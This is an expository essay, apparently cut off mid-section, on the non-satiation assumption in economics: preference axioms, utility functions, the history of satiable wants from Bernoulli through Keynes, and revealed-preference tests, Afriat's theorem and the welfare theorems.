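# Is more always better? Non-satiation, human desire and the limits of rational-choice models

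## The assumption that more is better, and what a rational chooser is

Non-satiation is the assumption, standard in economic theory, that whatever a person has, there is something she would like better. Economists usually pair it with a second assumption, that her choices follow from one consistent ranking of her options. Together they give the economist's model of the consumer, who ranks everything she could buy and picks the best she can afford. Someone who has had enough can still be rational in the economist's sense, because her choices can still follow from a consistent ranking. Most of the terms below help keep the two assumptions separate. Both now also matter to AI researchers, who use people's choices to work out what an AI system should aim at.

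### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "an agent prefers X to Y". Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) model this in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* by imagining a questionnaire that asks a person, for every pair of options x and y, whether she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. Economists write x ≽ y when she finds x at least as good as y, and x ≻ y when she finds it strictly better. The questionnaire doesn't record how strong a preference is, so someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee gives the same answer as someone who loves tea and hates coffee.

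A chooser's comparisons of her options form a preference relation if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner has complete preferences over a menu if, for every two dishes, she can say which she would rather have or that she doesn't mind. Transitivity means that if she finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then she finds x at least as good as z. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (Hausman, 2023) gives the example of a woman who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries, and so ought to prefer cherries to strawberries.

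Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some options. He suggests treating completeness as a condition for the theory to apply, since a person who cannot compare two options cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. Many everyday choices do not require complete preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A diner who knows she wants the soup does not need to rank the fish against the pie.

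Transitivity has a stronger defence, which philosophers call the money pump. Suppose a man prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and that he owns z. He should be willing to pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and another to swap x for z. He would then own z again, having paid three fees.

A person can fall into such a cycle without being foolish. Osborne and Rubinstein describe someone who judges options on three criteria and, of any two options, prefers the one that wins on most criteria. Suppose she ranks three flats A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on light; and C, A, B on the journey to work. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time on two criteria out of three. Each comparison is sensible, but the three together don't produce a ranking.

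A defender of the man with the money pump might reply that he never contradicted himself, because "x when the alternative is y" is a different thing from "x when the alternative is z". Hausman points out that this reply could make transitivity trivial, since anyone could excuse any cycle of preferences by slightly redescribing the options. To block the reply, we need a rule about which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. So even requiring only that preferences be consistent depends on some judgement about what it is reasonable to care about.

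A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options: u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Hausman pictures a person writing her options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and ties on the same line, and then labelling the lines with any numbers that increase up the page. If bread is above a banana and a banana is above an apple, the numbers 3, 2, 1 will do, and so will 900, 2, −17. Economists call such numbers ordinal, because only their order carries information. A person who "maximises utility" picks an option that she ranks no lower than any other she believes she has. Utility in this sense is not pleasure or usefulness, and nobody accumulates it.

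Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list can be represented by a utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by removing the worst options, then the worst of those that remain, until none are left. Each option's utility is the number of the round in which it is removed. For infinitely many options, theorists add continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes in two options do not overturn a strict preference between them.

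### Choice under risk

Most actions have uncertain results, and ranking them does not settle what to do. Hausman gives the example of Amy, who sees a lost dog and considers catching it. She puts a probability of 0.6 on returning it to its owner, 0.3 on its running away, and 0.1 on its biting her before it runs. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking past has a utility of 0 for her, returning the dog 5, a wasted chase −1 and a bite −50. Catching the dog then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−50) = −2.3, so she walks past. If a bite were only −20, the expected utility would be 0.7 and she would try to catch the dog.

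Ordinal numbers are not enough here, because the average depends on the size of the gaps between them. A further axiom, independence, gives those gaps a meaning. Under this axiom, if two gambles differ in only one prize, a person should prefer the gamble whose prize she prefers. For example, a café owner might offer a customer two gambles on a coin flip. Both give her a biscuit on tails, but on heads one gives her tea and the other gives her coffee. If she prefers tea to coffee, independence requires her to prefer the gamble with tea. The biscuit does not affect the comparison, because ½u(tea) + ½u(biscuit) exceeds ½u(coffee) + ½u(biscuit) exactly when u(tea) exceeds u(coffee). The axiom looks like common sense, because the tea gamble may turn out better and cannot turn out worse. As Hausman notes, many theorists nevertheless reject it. Some violations of it also look rational.

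If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy independence, completeness, transitivity and some more technical conditions, they determine her utilities except for the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. An observer can set the utility of an apple at 0 and of bread at 1, then offer her a choice between a pineapple for certain and a gamble that pays bread with probability p and an apple otherwise. The pineapple's utility is the value of p at which she is indifferent.

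### Monotone preferences, local non-satiation and satiation

Nothing so far implies that more is better. Economists state that idea in terms of bundles, which are lists of quantities such as three loaves and seven eggs. Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish two versions. Preferences are monotone if adding more of every good makes a bundle strictly better and adding more of only one good makes it no worse. They are strongly monotone if adding more of any single good makes the bundle strictly better. Someone with three pairs of shoes who would gain from a fourth pair, but not from an extra left shoe, has preferences that are monotone but not strongly monotone.

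A satiation point, or bliss point, is an option to which a person prefers no other. Local non-satiation rules out such points and also requires that, for every option, there is a strictly better one within any distance ε, however small. Consider someone who cares only about the number of full thousands of dollars in her account. She is never satiated, because she always prefers to have another thousand. But at $3,500 she is indifferent to gaining or losing ten dollars, so local non-satiation fails. The condition also assumes that goods are finely divisible. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that π tables or a ninth of a car mean little, and treat continuous quantities as a convenience.

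Monotone preferences always satisfy local non-satiation. *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand* (Border, 2019) gives a short proof. If we add the same small amount λ of every good to any bundle of n goods, the new bundle is better by monotonicity. It lies λ√n away from the old one, so for any distance ε, a λ smaller than ε/√n keeps the new bundle within ε of the old one.

Preferences can be locally non-satiated without being monotone. Border offers the utility function u(x, y) = y − (1 − x)². If x is bowls of soup at dinner and y is the amount of everything else, more soup is better up to one bowl and worse after that. Going from one bowl to three while y stays at 5 lowers utility from 5 to 1, so these preferences are not monotone. Yet a slight increase in y improves any bundle, which is enough for local non-satiation. From three bowls, slightly less soup is also an improvement,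 so the better bundle nearby need not contain more of anything. Local non-satiation does rule out a world containing only bads, things people want less of, because having nothing would then be best.

The economist Jehle (2002) explains in *Question about local non satiation* that the weaker condition, local non-satiation, is the useful one because the aim is to assume as little as possible about preferences while ensuring, together with continuity, that the consumer spends her whole budget.

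### Satiated, diminishing and bounded utility

Three further ideas are easy to confuse, and a function of a single good x can illustrate each.

| x | 10x − x² | √x | 1 − e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.236 | 0.993 |
| 6 | 24 | 2.449 | 0.998 |
| 16 | −96 | 4 | 0.9999999 |
| 100 | −9,000 | 10 | just under 1 |

All three functions have diminishing marginal utility, so each further unit adds less than the one before. With 10x − x², successive units add 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the sixth takes 1 away. The slope is 10 − 2x, which reaches zero at the satiation point, x = 5. The slopes of √x and 1 − e^(−x) are 1/(2√x) and e^(−x). Both shrink towards zero but never reach it, so neither function has a satiation point. The function √x grows without limit (a trillion units give a utility of a million), whereas 1 − e^(−x) is bounded,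 staying below 1. A function can therefore have diminishing marginal utility, and even an upper bound, without having a satiation point.

When the only task is to rank amounts received for certain, √x and 1 − e^(−x) represent exactly the same preferences, since both rank more above less. Hausman (2023), in *Demand and Consumer Choice*, concludes more generally that where utilities only represent a ranking, the differences between them are arbitrary and talk of diminishing marginal utility makes no sense. Satiation, however, is part of the ranking itself. A person with utility 10x − x² ranks five units above six, and any renumbering that preserves the ranking keeps that order.

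The other two functions lead to different choices about gambles. For a person with √x, an even chance of 16 units or nothing has an expected utility of 2, the same as 4 units for certain, so she would take the gamble if the prize were any larger. For a person with 1 − e^(−x), an even chance of any prize or nothing has an expected utility below ½, which is the utility of about 0.69 units for certain. She would therefore choose one certain unit over an even chance of a billion, even though she always prefers more to less.

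### Why a rational chooser may be satiated

Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a consumer who has an ideal bundle and ranks every other bundle by how close it is to that ideal. Suppose her ideal cup of tea has two spoons of sugar and three of milk, and she measures distance by adding up the differences. A cup with four of sugar and three of milk and a cup with two of sugar and one of milk are both 2 away from the ideal, so she is indifferent between them. She prefers a cup with two of each, which is only 1 away. Since she ranks cups by a single number, she can compare any two and her rankings never form a cycle, so her preferences are complete and transitive. Her utility function is minus the distance, and if she ranks gambles by their average utility, she satisfies independence as well. She is fully rational by the economist's definition, even though more than three spoons of milk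 makes her tea worse.

Hausman also separates rationality from acquisitiveness, listing them as distinct postulates about consumers, and he has consumers prefer larger bundles only "up to some point of satiation (that is typically unattained)". Non-satiation concerns what people want, while transitivity and independence require only that their preferences fit together. Hausman observes that, under this model, a man who prefers mouse droppings to carrots is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Some find this too permissive. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person who is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday, and such a person's preferences could still be consistent.

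Someone can also have irrational preferences without wanting a lot. The flat-hunter whose preferences cycle would always rather live in a different flat, but that is because her ranking is inconsistent, not because she wants a great deal. Evidence that people stop wanting more therefore doesn't count against their rationality, and studies of cyclic preferences reveal little about how much people want.

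### Four meanings of "people always want more"

The everyday phrase "people always want more" covers at least four claims, and an observation that refutes one can leave the rest standing.

The boldest assumption is that people want more of each good, which is called strong monotonicity. Turning down a free second dessert, or paying to have an old sofa taken away, is evidence against it. Economists often answer by assuming free disposal, meaning that people can throw unwanted goods away at no cost. Hausman considers another answer, that even an altruist might prefer five computers to four because she can sell the fifth and give the money to charity. He responds to the objection that selling a computer takes time and trouble by arguing that the bundle with five computers then also contains less leisure, so it is not simply a larger bundle. Evidence on this assumption has to hold everything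 else fixed, which is hard to do.

A much weaker claim is that people always want more of some good. Local non-satiation is the still weaker claim that some small change in what a person consumes would make her better off. A diner who refuses dessert doesn't contradict it, because she may still want a longer holiday. A counterexample would be someone whom no small change in consumption would make better off. In practice, the closest case would be people who leave income unspent although they want neither to save it nor to give it away.

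The claim that people always want more money is about a means, and Hausman warns that his label "acquisitive" may misleadingly suggest a love of money rather than of what it buys. When people can spend freely, the claim follows from local non-satiation. A person with a larger budget can afford her old best bundle with money to spare, so she can also afford every bundle close enough to it, and one of those is better. Choices between offers that differ only in the amount of money provide direct evidence about the claim. Someone who turns down a better-paid job with longer hours may be choosing leisure, so that choice is not a counterexample.

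The last claim is that more money makes people happier. This is a claim about what causes people's feelings, so their choices alone cannot settle it. Testing it requires measuring mood or life satisfaction across incomes or, better, before and after a person's income changes. If happiness stopped rising at some income, people above that income might still want more money, because utility in the economist's sense is a place in a ranking and not a feeling. A woman's repeated choice of higher pay doesn't show that it makes her happier, since she may be wrong about what the money will do for her or may want it for her children.

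## How satiable wants gave way to non-satiation, 1738 to 1938

Most of the economists who first wrote about wants in detail thought that a person could have enough of any particular thing. By the late 1930s, their successors' standard model was of a consumer who never has enough overall. They adopted this model partly by arguing that new wants replace old ones, and partly by no longer discussing wants at all.

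### Bernoulli on the value of money

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli came to the subject in 1738 through a puzzle about gambling. In the version in *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, a player flips a coin until it shows heads and receives 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tails before it. She has a ½ chance of $1, a ¼ chance of $2, a ⅛ chance of $4, and so on. Each prize adds 50 cents to the average payout, and there are infinitely many prizes, so the average is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would give up everything she owns to play.

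In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, Bernoulli proposed valuing such a gamble by the utility of its prizes. He assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, so an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for someone with $1,000 as for someone with $10,000. Adding up these small gains makes utility the logarithm of wealth, u(w) = ln w. In the coin game, each prize has a utility only ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the one before, but is half as likely. The average utility is ln 2, the utility of $2, so a player who owned nothing else would swap the game for any sum above $2.

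Like √x, the logarithm rises more and more slowly but has no peak or ceiling. Doubling a fortune adds 0.69 to the logarithm, whether the fortune grows from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. An endless rise is plausible for money because money can buy whatever its owner wants next. Bernoulli wrote that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from the same gain, but that a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 ducats more to buy his freedom may value them more than a poorer man would.

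According to *Daniel Bernoulli, the Saint Petersburg Paradox, and Marginal Utility* (2024), Bernoulli had the concept of marginal utility long before the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who passed over Bernoulli's essay. Most nineteenth-century economists began with appetites instead.

### Wants that come to an end

In 1854 Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a retired Prussian official, published two laws of enjoyment. Under the first, an enjoyment weakens the longer it continues without a break, until the person is satiated. Under the second, a person who has too little time to enjoy everything in full does best to stop each enjoyment when its last moments are as pleasant as those of the others. In Gossen's account, a person can satiate any single want, and only a lack of time keeps him from satiating them all.

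The Austrian economist Carl Menger described in more detail how a single want changes as it is satisfied in *Principles of Economics* (1871). The first food a person eats keeps him alive, and the next keeps him healthy. After that he eats for pleasure, which weakens until he is indifferent to more food. Eating beyond that point becomes painful and finally endangers his life. Housing follows a similar course. Someone with shelter and enough space for his health may add a ballroom or a hunting lodge, but Menger thought everyone would eventually find further rooms a burden.

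Menger then gave the number 10 to the satisfactions on which life depends and lower numbers to others. In his scheme, the importance of each want falls step by step to 0 as the person satisfies it. Food starts at 10 and tobacco at 6. The table below shows these two wants and a third, for games of chess, with an invented starting figure of 3. The table assumes that every unit costs one coin. Menger's translators point out that his comparison needs some such assumption, because otherwise a unit of food and a unit of tobacco would not be alternatives.

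| Unit | Food | Tobacco | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 2nd | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 3rd | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 4th | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5th | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6th | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7th | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8th | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9th | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10th | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11th | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A man with four coins spends them all on food, and the four purchases are worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 to him. More food and his first tobacco are then both worth 6, so he buys one with his fifth coin and the other with his sixth. He keeps dividing his money between the two until more of either is worth only 3, the same as his first game of chess, so he first plays chess with his eleventh, twelfth or thirteenth coin. He turns to tobacco and chess because he has already met the more urgent part of his want for food, though he never wanted food in general less than either.

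Jevons, who published his theory in the same year as Menger, also held that the utility of a further unit of food falls as a person eats. He thought people would still go on wanting, for two reasons. The first, as summarised in *Doomed to Consume?* (Pettini and Musikanski, 2022), is that a new need inevitably arises once a person has satisfied an old one. The second is that some desires, such as those for works of art or scientific knowledge, have hardly any limit. The second reason is enough by itself, because a person with even one limitless want can never be satiated overall.

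Alfred Marshall, whose 1890 textbook trained a generation of English-speaking economists, relied mainly on the first reason. He thought that wants were endlessly various but that each had a limit. He also described how the variety grew over time. For example, fire let people cook the same food in many ways, and once they were used to variety, they disliked monotony.

### Does a new want always appear?

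Going from "each want is satiable" to "the person is never satiated" requires a further premise. For example, after spending 19 coins, the man in the table has ten units of food, six of tobacco and three games of chess, and a twentieth coin would add nothing. Menger's full table has ten wants, starting at 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and someone with only those wants would be satiated after 55 units.

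In general, suppose a person's utility is the sum v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ), where xᵢ is the amount of the i-th good, and each vᵢ reaches its maximum at some amount sᵢ. Then no bundle is better than (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), so that bundle is a satiation point. If a person has finitely many wants that do not affect one another, and each can be satiated, then the person can be satiated too. For her never to be satiated, her list of wants must be endless. Any finite budget then satisfies only finitely many of them, so some always remain.

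Even if wants recur, as a defender might answer, someone with a finite life and enough coins would still reach satiation. The man with twenty coins could save the last one for tomorrow, when he will be hungry again, but this only delays satiation.

An endless list of wants could mean that new wants appear one after another over a lifetime or over centuries, as Marshall described, or that a person has endlessly many wants at one time. Non-satiation, as economists use the term, requires the second meaning because it concerns a single ranking at a single time. Menger was willing to suppose that human needs grow without end, but he insisted that the quantity of goods people need in any given period is finite. Stigler (1937), in *The Economics of Carl Menger*, likewise reads him as treating the growth of wants as a historical process and a person's requirements over a short enough period as a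 fixed quantity.

Menger could therefore describe a satiated society without contradiction. He called a good economic only if people need more of it than they have. Villagers who need a thousand pails of water a day and live beside a brook that carries a hundred thousand don't economise on water or place any value on any one pail. If every good were that plentiful, nobody would have any wealth in Menger's sense, yet he thought this would be the highest state of welfare. In his theory people want more because goods are scarce, and he assumed nothing about whether they would still want more if goods were plentiful.

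Researchers can test whether new wants arise as fast as people satisfy old ones, for example by surveying people at different incomes about what they would like to have.

### Keynes's two kinds of need

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published as the world economy was falling into depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued that people in rich countries could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps much sooner than they realised. Absolute needs are those we feel whatever our neighbours' situation. He conceded that relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them makes us superior to others, may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. If everyone on a street buys a bigger car, nobody has moved ahead, and the desire to be ahead remains.

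He predicted that the standard of living in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. If there were no important wars and no important growth in population, the economic problem would then be solved or "within sight of solution". People would still need some work to be content, and he suggested a fifteen-hour week might be enough.

Keynes counted absolute needs as satisfied when we "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". This is a weaker condition than satiation in the economist's sense, because a woman who turns down overtime to paint still wants more time. Keynes's forecast could therefore have come true without contradicting local non-satiation.

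Later economists have mostly judged that Keynes was right about growth but wrong about how people would respond to it. *Revisiting Keynes* (Pecchi and Piga, 2008) collects essays by sixteen economists on his forecast. In one, Fabrizio Zilibotti calculated that an eightfold rise in living standards over a century requires growth of about 2.1 per cent a year. Actual growth had averaged 2.9 per cent over half a century, which would multiply living standards by 17 in a hundred years. Working hours had fallen by almost 30 per cent in both Europe and the United States between 1870 and 1930, so Keynes had reason to expect them to keep falling. The decline slowed sharply after the Second World War, especially in the United States. *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, published by Project Syndicate, calls his prediction "far off the mark".

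Long working hours are weak evidence that human desire has no limit, though some critics drew that conclusion. One contributor to the 2008 volume wrote that Keynes had failed to take account of "the boundlessness of human desire". But another contributor, Richard Freeman, argued that many people work for reasons other than money and would want more than fifteen hours a week under almost any conditions. People may also work long hours to keep up with their neighbours, and Keynes had already allowed that this need has no limit. Average incomes also don't show whether everyone's absolute needs have been met, and Pecchi and Piga fault Keynes for ignoring how unequally income would be distributed.

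### From wants to rankings

While Keynes was classifying needs, other economists were removing them from the theory of choice. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had argued around 1900 that ordinal utility is enough to predict a person's choices. He compared her preferences to a hill on a map, with contour lines joining bundles of goods she likes equally.

Menger's figures for food show what this change removed. The first four units add 10, 9, 8 and 7, so the totals are 10, 19, 27 and 34. Squaring the totals gives 100, 361, 729 and 1,156, which still rank more food above less. But the units now add 100, 261, 368 and 427, so each matters more than the last instead of less, although the man would make all the same choices.

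John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, of the London School of Economics, rebuilt the theory of demand on this basis in 1934. They replaced marginal utility with the rate at which a person is willing to give up one good for another. In the table above, a man with six units of food and no tobacco would trade one unit of food for his first unit of tobacco, because he would lose 5 and gain 6. With only four units of food he would refuse, because he would lose 7 to gain 6. An observer can offer him these trades and see which he accepts, without putting a number on either want. Hicks and Allen assumed that the more tobacco he has relative to food, the less food he will give up for another unit. That assumption replaced Gossen's first law, and it doesn't imply that any want is ever fully satisfied.

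A ranking of bundles leaves out why a person prefers one to another. She may want a coat because she is cold or because her sister has one, but the ranking is the same either way. It also omits Keynes's distinction, unless the bundles list what other people own. In 1938 Paul Samuelson moved further from motives by starting from purchases, an approach economists later called revealed preference.

Pareto's hill can have a summit, where a person wants nothing more, so economists who wanted to rule out satiation had to add a separate assumption. Earlier writers had given reasons for thinking that people always want something more, which readers could compare with their own experience. In the new theory, the same idea became a formal property of a preference ranking.

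### Cultural construction or modelling convenience

In *Beyond Non-Satiation* (2014), the University of Florence economist Pettini describes this history as one in which needs "disappear behind preferences". She argues that non-satiation is the result of a cultural process, though economists came to treat it as a fact about human beings. She cites Joseph Stiglitz's view that the economic system has created insatiable wants. She also draws on the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who hold that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships. On their account, people who lack these may pursue wealth or fame as a substitute. Since the substitute never meets the original need, they keep wanting more of it.

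The substitution account could explain why some people never seem to have enough, but it does not establish that culture is the cause. To show that, one would want to compare people's wants in societies with different economic systems, which Pettini does not do. She relies instead on a theory of the unconscious by the Italian psychiatrist Massimo Fagioli, from which she takes a distinction between finite material needs and unlimited personal "requirements". Her example of a requirement is a painter who is always eager to paint another picture, however good his last one was. By the economist's definition, this painter may well be non-satiated, since an extra hour in the studio would make him better off.

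The disagreement is partly about what the axiom means. Pettini takes it to mean that we would always be happier with more goods and money. That is a much stronger claim than local non-satiation, which is not about happiness.

An economist can also reply that the axiom is a modelling convenience. Pettini and Musikanski, who call non-satiation a myth, report that economists in the 1930s used axioms to mark the boundaries within which a theory holds. On that reading, an economist who assumes non-satiation limits her theory to people who could still use something more, as Menger limited economising to scarce goods, and makes no claim about human nature. The assumption is safe for a household deciding how to spend an ordinary wage. But it does not support the stronger claim that people would go on wanting more however rich they became, which an economist needs if she uses the axiom to dismiss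 Keynes's forecast.

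## What non-satiation does in economic theory, 1938 to 2026

Once economists stopped asking why people want things, they had to learn about preferences from purchases. In 1938 Samuelson proposed that if a woman buys a coat when she could have bought a bicycle for the same money, she reveals that she likes the coat at least as much. Economists can't draw any conclusions from this method unless they assume non-satiation. Theorists also use the assumption to show that markets can balance supply and demand and that the outcome is efficient.

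### Why purchases alone rule nothing out

Without further assumptions about a person's preferences, an economist can always find one consistent ranking of bundles of goods that explains her purchases at the prices she faced. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function, which gives every bundle the same number, fits any purchases, because a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. AI researchers who try to infer a person's goals from her behaviour face a similar problem, because a goal that she achieves equally well whatever she does fits any behaviour.

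Local non-satiation rules out a constant utility function. Suppose a person spends 5 coins on bundle x when bundle y would have cost 4. If she is locally non-satiated, some bundle z is better than y and close enough to it to cost less than 5. She could have bought z but chose x, so x is at least as good as z and therefore strictly better than y. An economist can therefore infer from a purchase that every strictly cheaper bundle was strictly worse, and two such inferences can contradict each other.

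For example, a shopper buys apples and pears on two days. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear 2, and she buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys two apples and one pear.

| | Cost of 1 apple, 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples, 1 pear |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 (bought) |

On Monday, a consumer passed over the bundle she would buy on Tuesday, even though it was cheaper. If her preferences are locally non-satiated, she must strictly prefer Monday's bundle. Her purchase on Tuesday implies the opposite, so no locally non-satiated ranking can produce both choices.

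The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this check to longer lists. Bundle x is revealed preferred to y if the person bought x when y cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost less. GARP rules out any chain in which x¹ is revealed preferred to x², x² to x³, and so on up to xᴷ, while xᴷ is strictly revealed preferred to x¹.

Real purchase records often violate GARP, so economists want to know how badly. In 1973 Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure this, based on a number e between 0 and 1. A bundle counts as no better than the one bought if it cost at most e times what the person spent, and as worse if it cost less than that. In the example, she spent 5 each time and the rejected bundle cost 4, or 0.8 of her spending. If e is above 0.8, both rejected bundles count as worse and the contradiction remains. At exactly 0.8, neither does and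 the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, the highest e that gives no contradiction. Some increasing utility function ranks each of her purchases at least as high as everything that cost up to 80 per cent of it, though something costing between 4 and 5 may have been better.

She could make exactly these purchases without being inconsistent, even though an index of 0.8 makes them look like a mistake that wasted up to a fifth of her money. Suppose she wants three pieces of fruit, does not mind which, and has no other use for money. Both bundles then satisfy her completely, and paying 5 is as good as paying less. GARP therefore jointly tests whether a person's choices follow from one ranking and whether she is never satiated. An economist who reads a violation as inconsistency is assuming that the coin she could have saved was worth something to her.

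### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who buys according to a consistent, locally non-satiated ranking satisfies GARP. Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse also holds. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some locally non-satiated ranking explains it, and so does a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave (it never curves upwards).

His method builds the function from the data. For each purchase t, one looks for a number uₜ, the utility of the bundle bought, and a positive number λₜ, the value to the person of one more coin at the time. The numbers must satisfy, for every pair of purchases s and t,

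uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

In words, bundle s can be better than bundle t by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost. For the shopper above, the two conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive. If both λs are zero, equal utilities satisfy the conditions. A λ of zero means another coin is worth nothing to her, as for the shopper who wants only three pieces of fruit.

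Suppose instead that she buys three apples and one pear on Monday, and one apple and three pears on Tuesday. Each bundle costs 5 on the day she buys it and 7 on the other day, so she could not afford the other bundle on either day. Setting both u values to 0 and both λ values to 1 satisfies the conditions, since 0 ≤ 0 + (7 − 5). Afriat's function is then the smaller of two numbers, U(a, p) = min(a + 2p − 5, 2a + p − 5), where a is apples and p is pears. On Monday, no bundle she can afford raises the first number, and therefore U, above zero. Her purchase gives U = 0, so it is a best choice. The same argument applies to Tuesday, using the second number.

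If an economist already assumes local non-satiation, no finite list of purchases at positive prices could contradict the further assumption that more of every good is better. Suppose a diner always wants more of other things, but any soup beyond one bowl makes her dinner worse. She never pays for a second bowl, so her purchases look like those of someone who would enjoy it but prefers to spend the money on other things. To discover her dislike, an observer would have to give her free soup or pay her to eat it. A model in which shoppers always want more of every good may therefore fit their purchases perfectly and still misdescribe what they want.

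The test also depends on goods being divisible. A man with 1.50 to spend might like an apple and a pear equally and be able to buy only whole fruit. He buys a pear for 1.40 when an apple costs 1, and the next day, with the prices swapped, he buys an apple for 1.40. He has violated GARP even if he always prefers two fruits to one, because the 40 cents he could have saved would not have bought another fruit. Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Polisson and Quah that one divisible good is enough to restore the test, even if the observer never sees purchases of it.

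A consumer can also satisfy GARP while making very poor choices. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who buys income for two equally likely states of the world, such as heads and tails. A dollar payable on heads costs 2, and a dollar payable on tails costs 1. She buys one heads dollar when the same money would have bought two tails dollars, so she turns down an equal chance of twice the prize. She still satisfies GARP, because she has made no other purchase with which this one could be inconsistent. To rule out her choice, an economist must also assume that people prefer a gamble offering better chances of more money.

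### Spending the whole budget

A locally non-satiated consumer spends her whole budget, because if she had money left over, she could afford a nearby bundle that she likes better. Money set aside for next year counts as spent if the list of goods includes next year's consumption.

Adding up these budgets gives Walras's law, named after the nineteenth-century French economist Léon Walras. In an economy without production, a person's income is the market value of what she owns. If everyone spends exactly that, the total value of what people want to have equals the total value of what exists. Suppose the only goods are bread, which costs 2 coins a loaf, and tea, which costs 1 coin a packet. If people want 10 more loaves than there are, they must also want 20 fewer packets of tea than there are, because they plan to pay for the extra bread with tea. A price that balances the bread market therefore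 also balances the tea market. In general, an economist looking for prices that clear every market can leave one out. If some people are satiated, the total value of what people want can be less than the total value of what exists, because some satiated people plan to spend less than their income.

### The step in the first welfare theorem

Economists call a set of prices and purchases a competitive equilibrium if everyone buys her best affordable bundle and total purchases equal total supply. They call an allocation Pareto optimal if no other possible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium among locally non-satiated people is Pareto optimal.

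The proof supposes the opposite, that some rearrangement of the same goods helps at least one person and harms nobody. Anyone who gains must receive a bundle that costs more than her income, or she would have bought it. Anyone who neither gains nor loses must receive a bundle that costs at least her income. If it cost less, she could have afforded a nearby bundle that she liked better than it, and so better than what she bought. The rearranged goods therefore cost more in total than everyone's combined income. But they are the same goods at the same prices, so their total cost must equal that combined income. This contradiction shows that no such rearrangement exists.

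Only the claim about people who neither gain nor lose uses local non-satiation, and it does so in the same way that the revealed-preference test did to show that cheaper bundles were strictly worse. Another assumption can replace local non-satiation here. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices*, note that the theorem can fail without some "cheapest bundle" property, meaning roughly that nobody could have obtained something equally good for less. The theorem still holds if a satiated shopper looks for the lowest price, but it can fail if she buys goods she has no use for.

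Without either assumption, it still holds that no rearrangement can make everyone strictly better off at once, because the claim about people who gain does not require non-satiation. But this guarantees little. Nothing can make a fully satiated person strictly better off, so any allocation that satiates one person meets this weaker standard. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2020) warn in *Fairness and Efficiency for Allocations with Participation Constraints* that the standard is compatible with waste.

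### A bread economy with a satiated owner

An economy with one good is enough to show both problems that satiation causes. Person A owns six loaves of bread, person B owns two, and the price of a loaf is 1. B always wants more bread, while A's wants differ from row to row in the table.

| A's wants | What happens without dividends | Is it efficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Always wants more | A eats 6, B eats 2 | Yes |
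| Indifferent to anything above 4 | A keeps 6, B eats 2 | No |
| Wants exactly 4 | A wants 4, B can pay for 2, nobody buys the other 2 | No equilibrium exists |

In the middle row, A cannot do better than keep her six loaves, and B spends all he has on two. Purchases equal supply, so this is an equilibrium. But moving two loaves from A to B would make him better off without making her worse off. The proof of the welfare theorem fails here because four loaves are as good for A as six and cost less, and no amount close to four is better for her.

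In the bottom row, a fifth loaf would make A worse off. At any positive price she demands four loaves and B demands two, so two of the eight have no buyer. Cutting the price does not help, because B's income consists of bread and falls with the price. At a price of zero, or a negative price at which people pay to get rid of bread, B would demand an unlimited amount.

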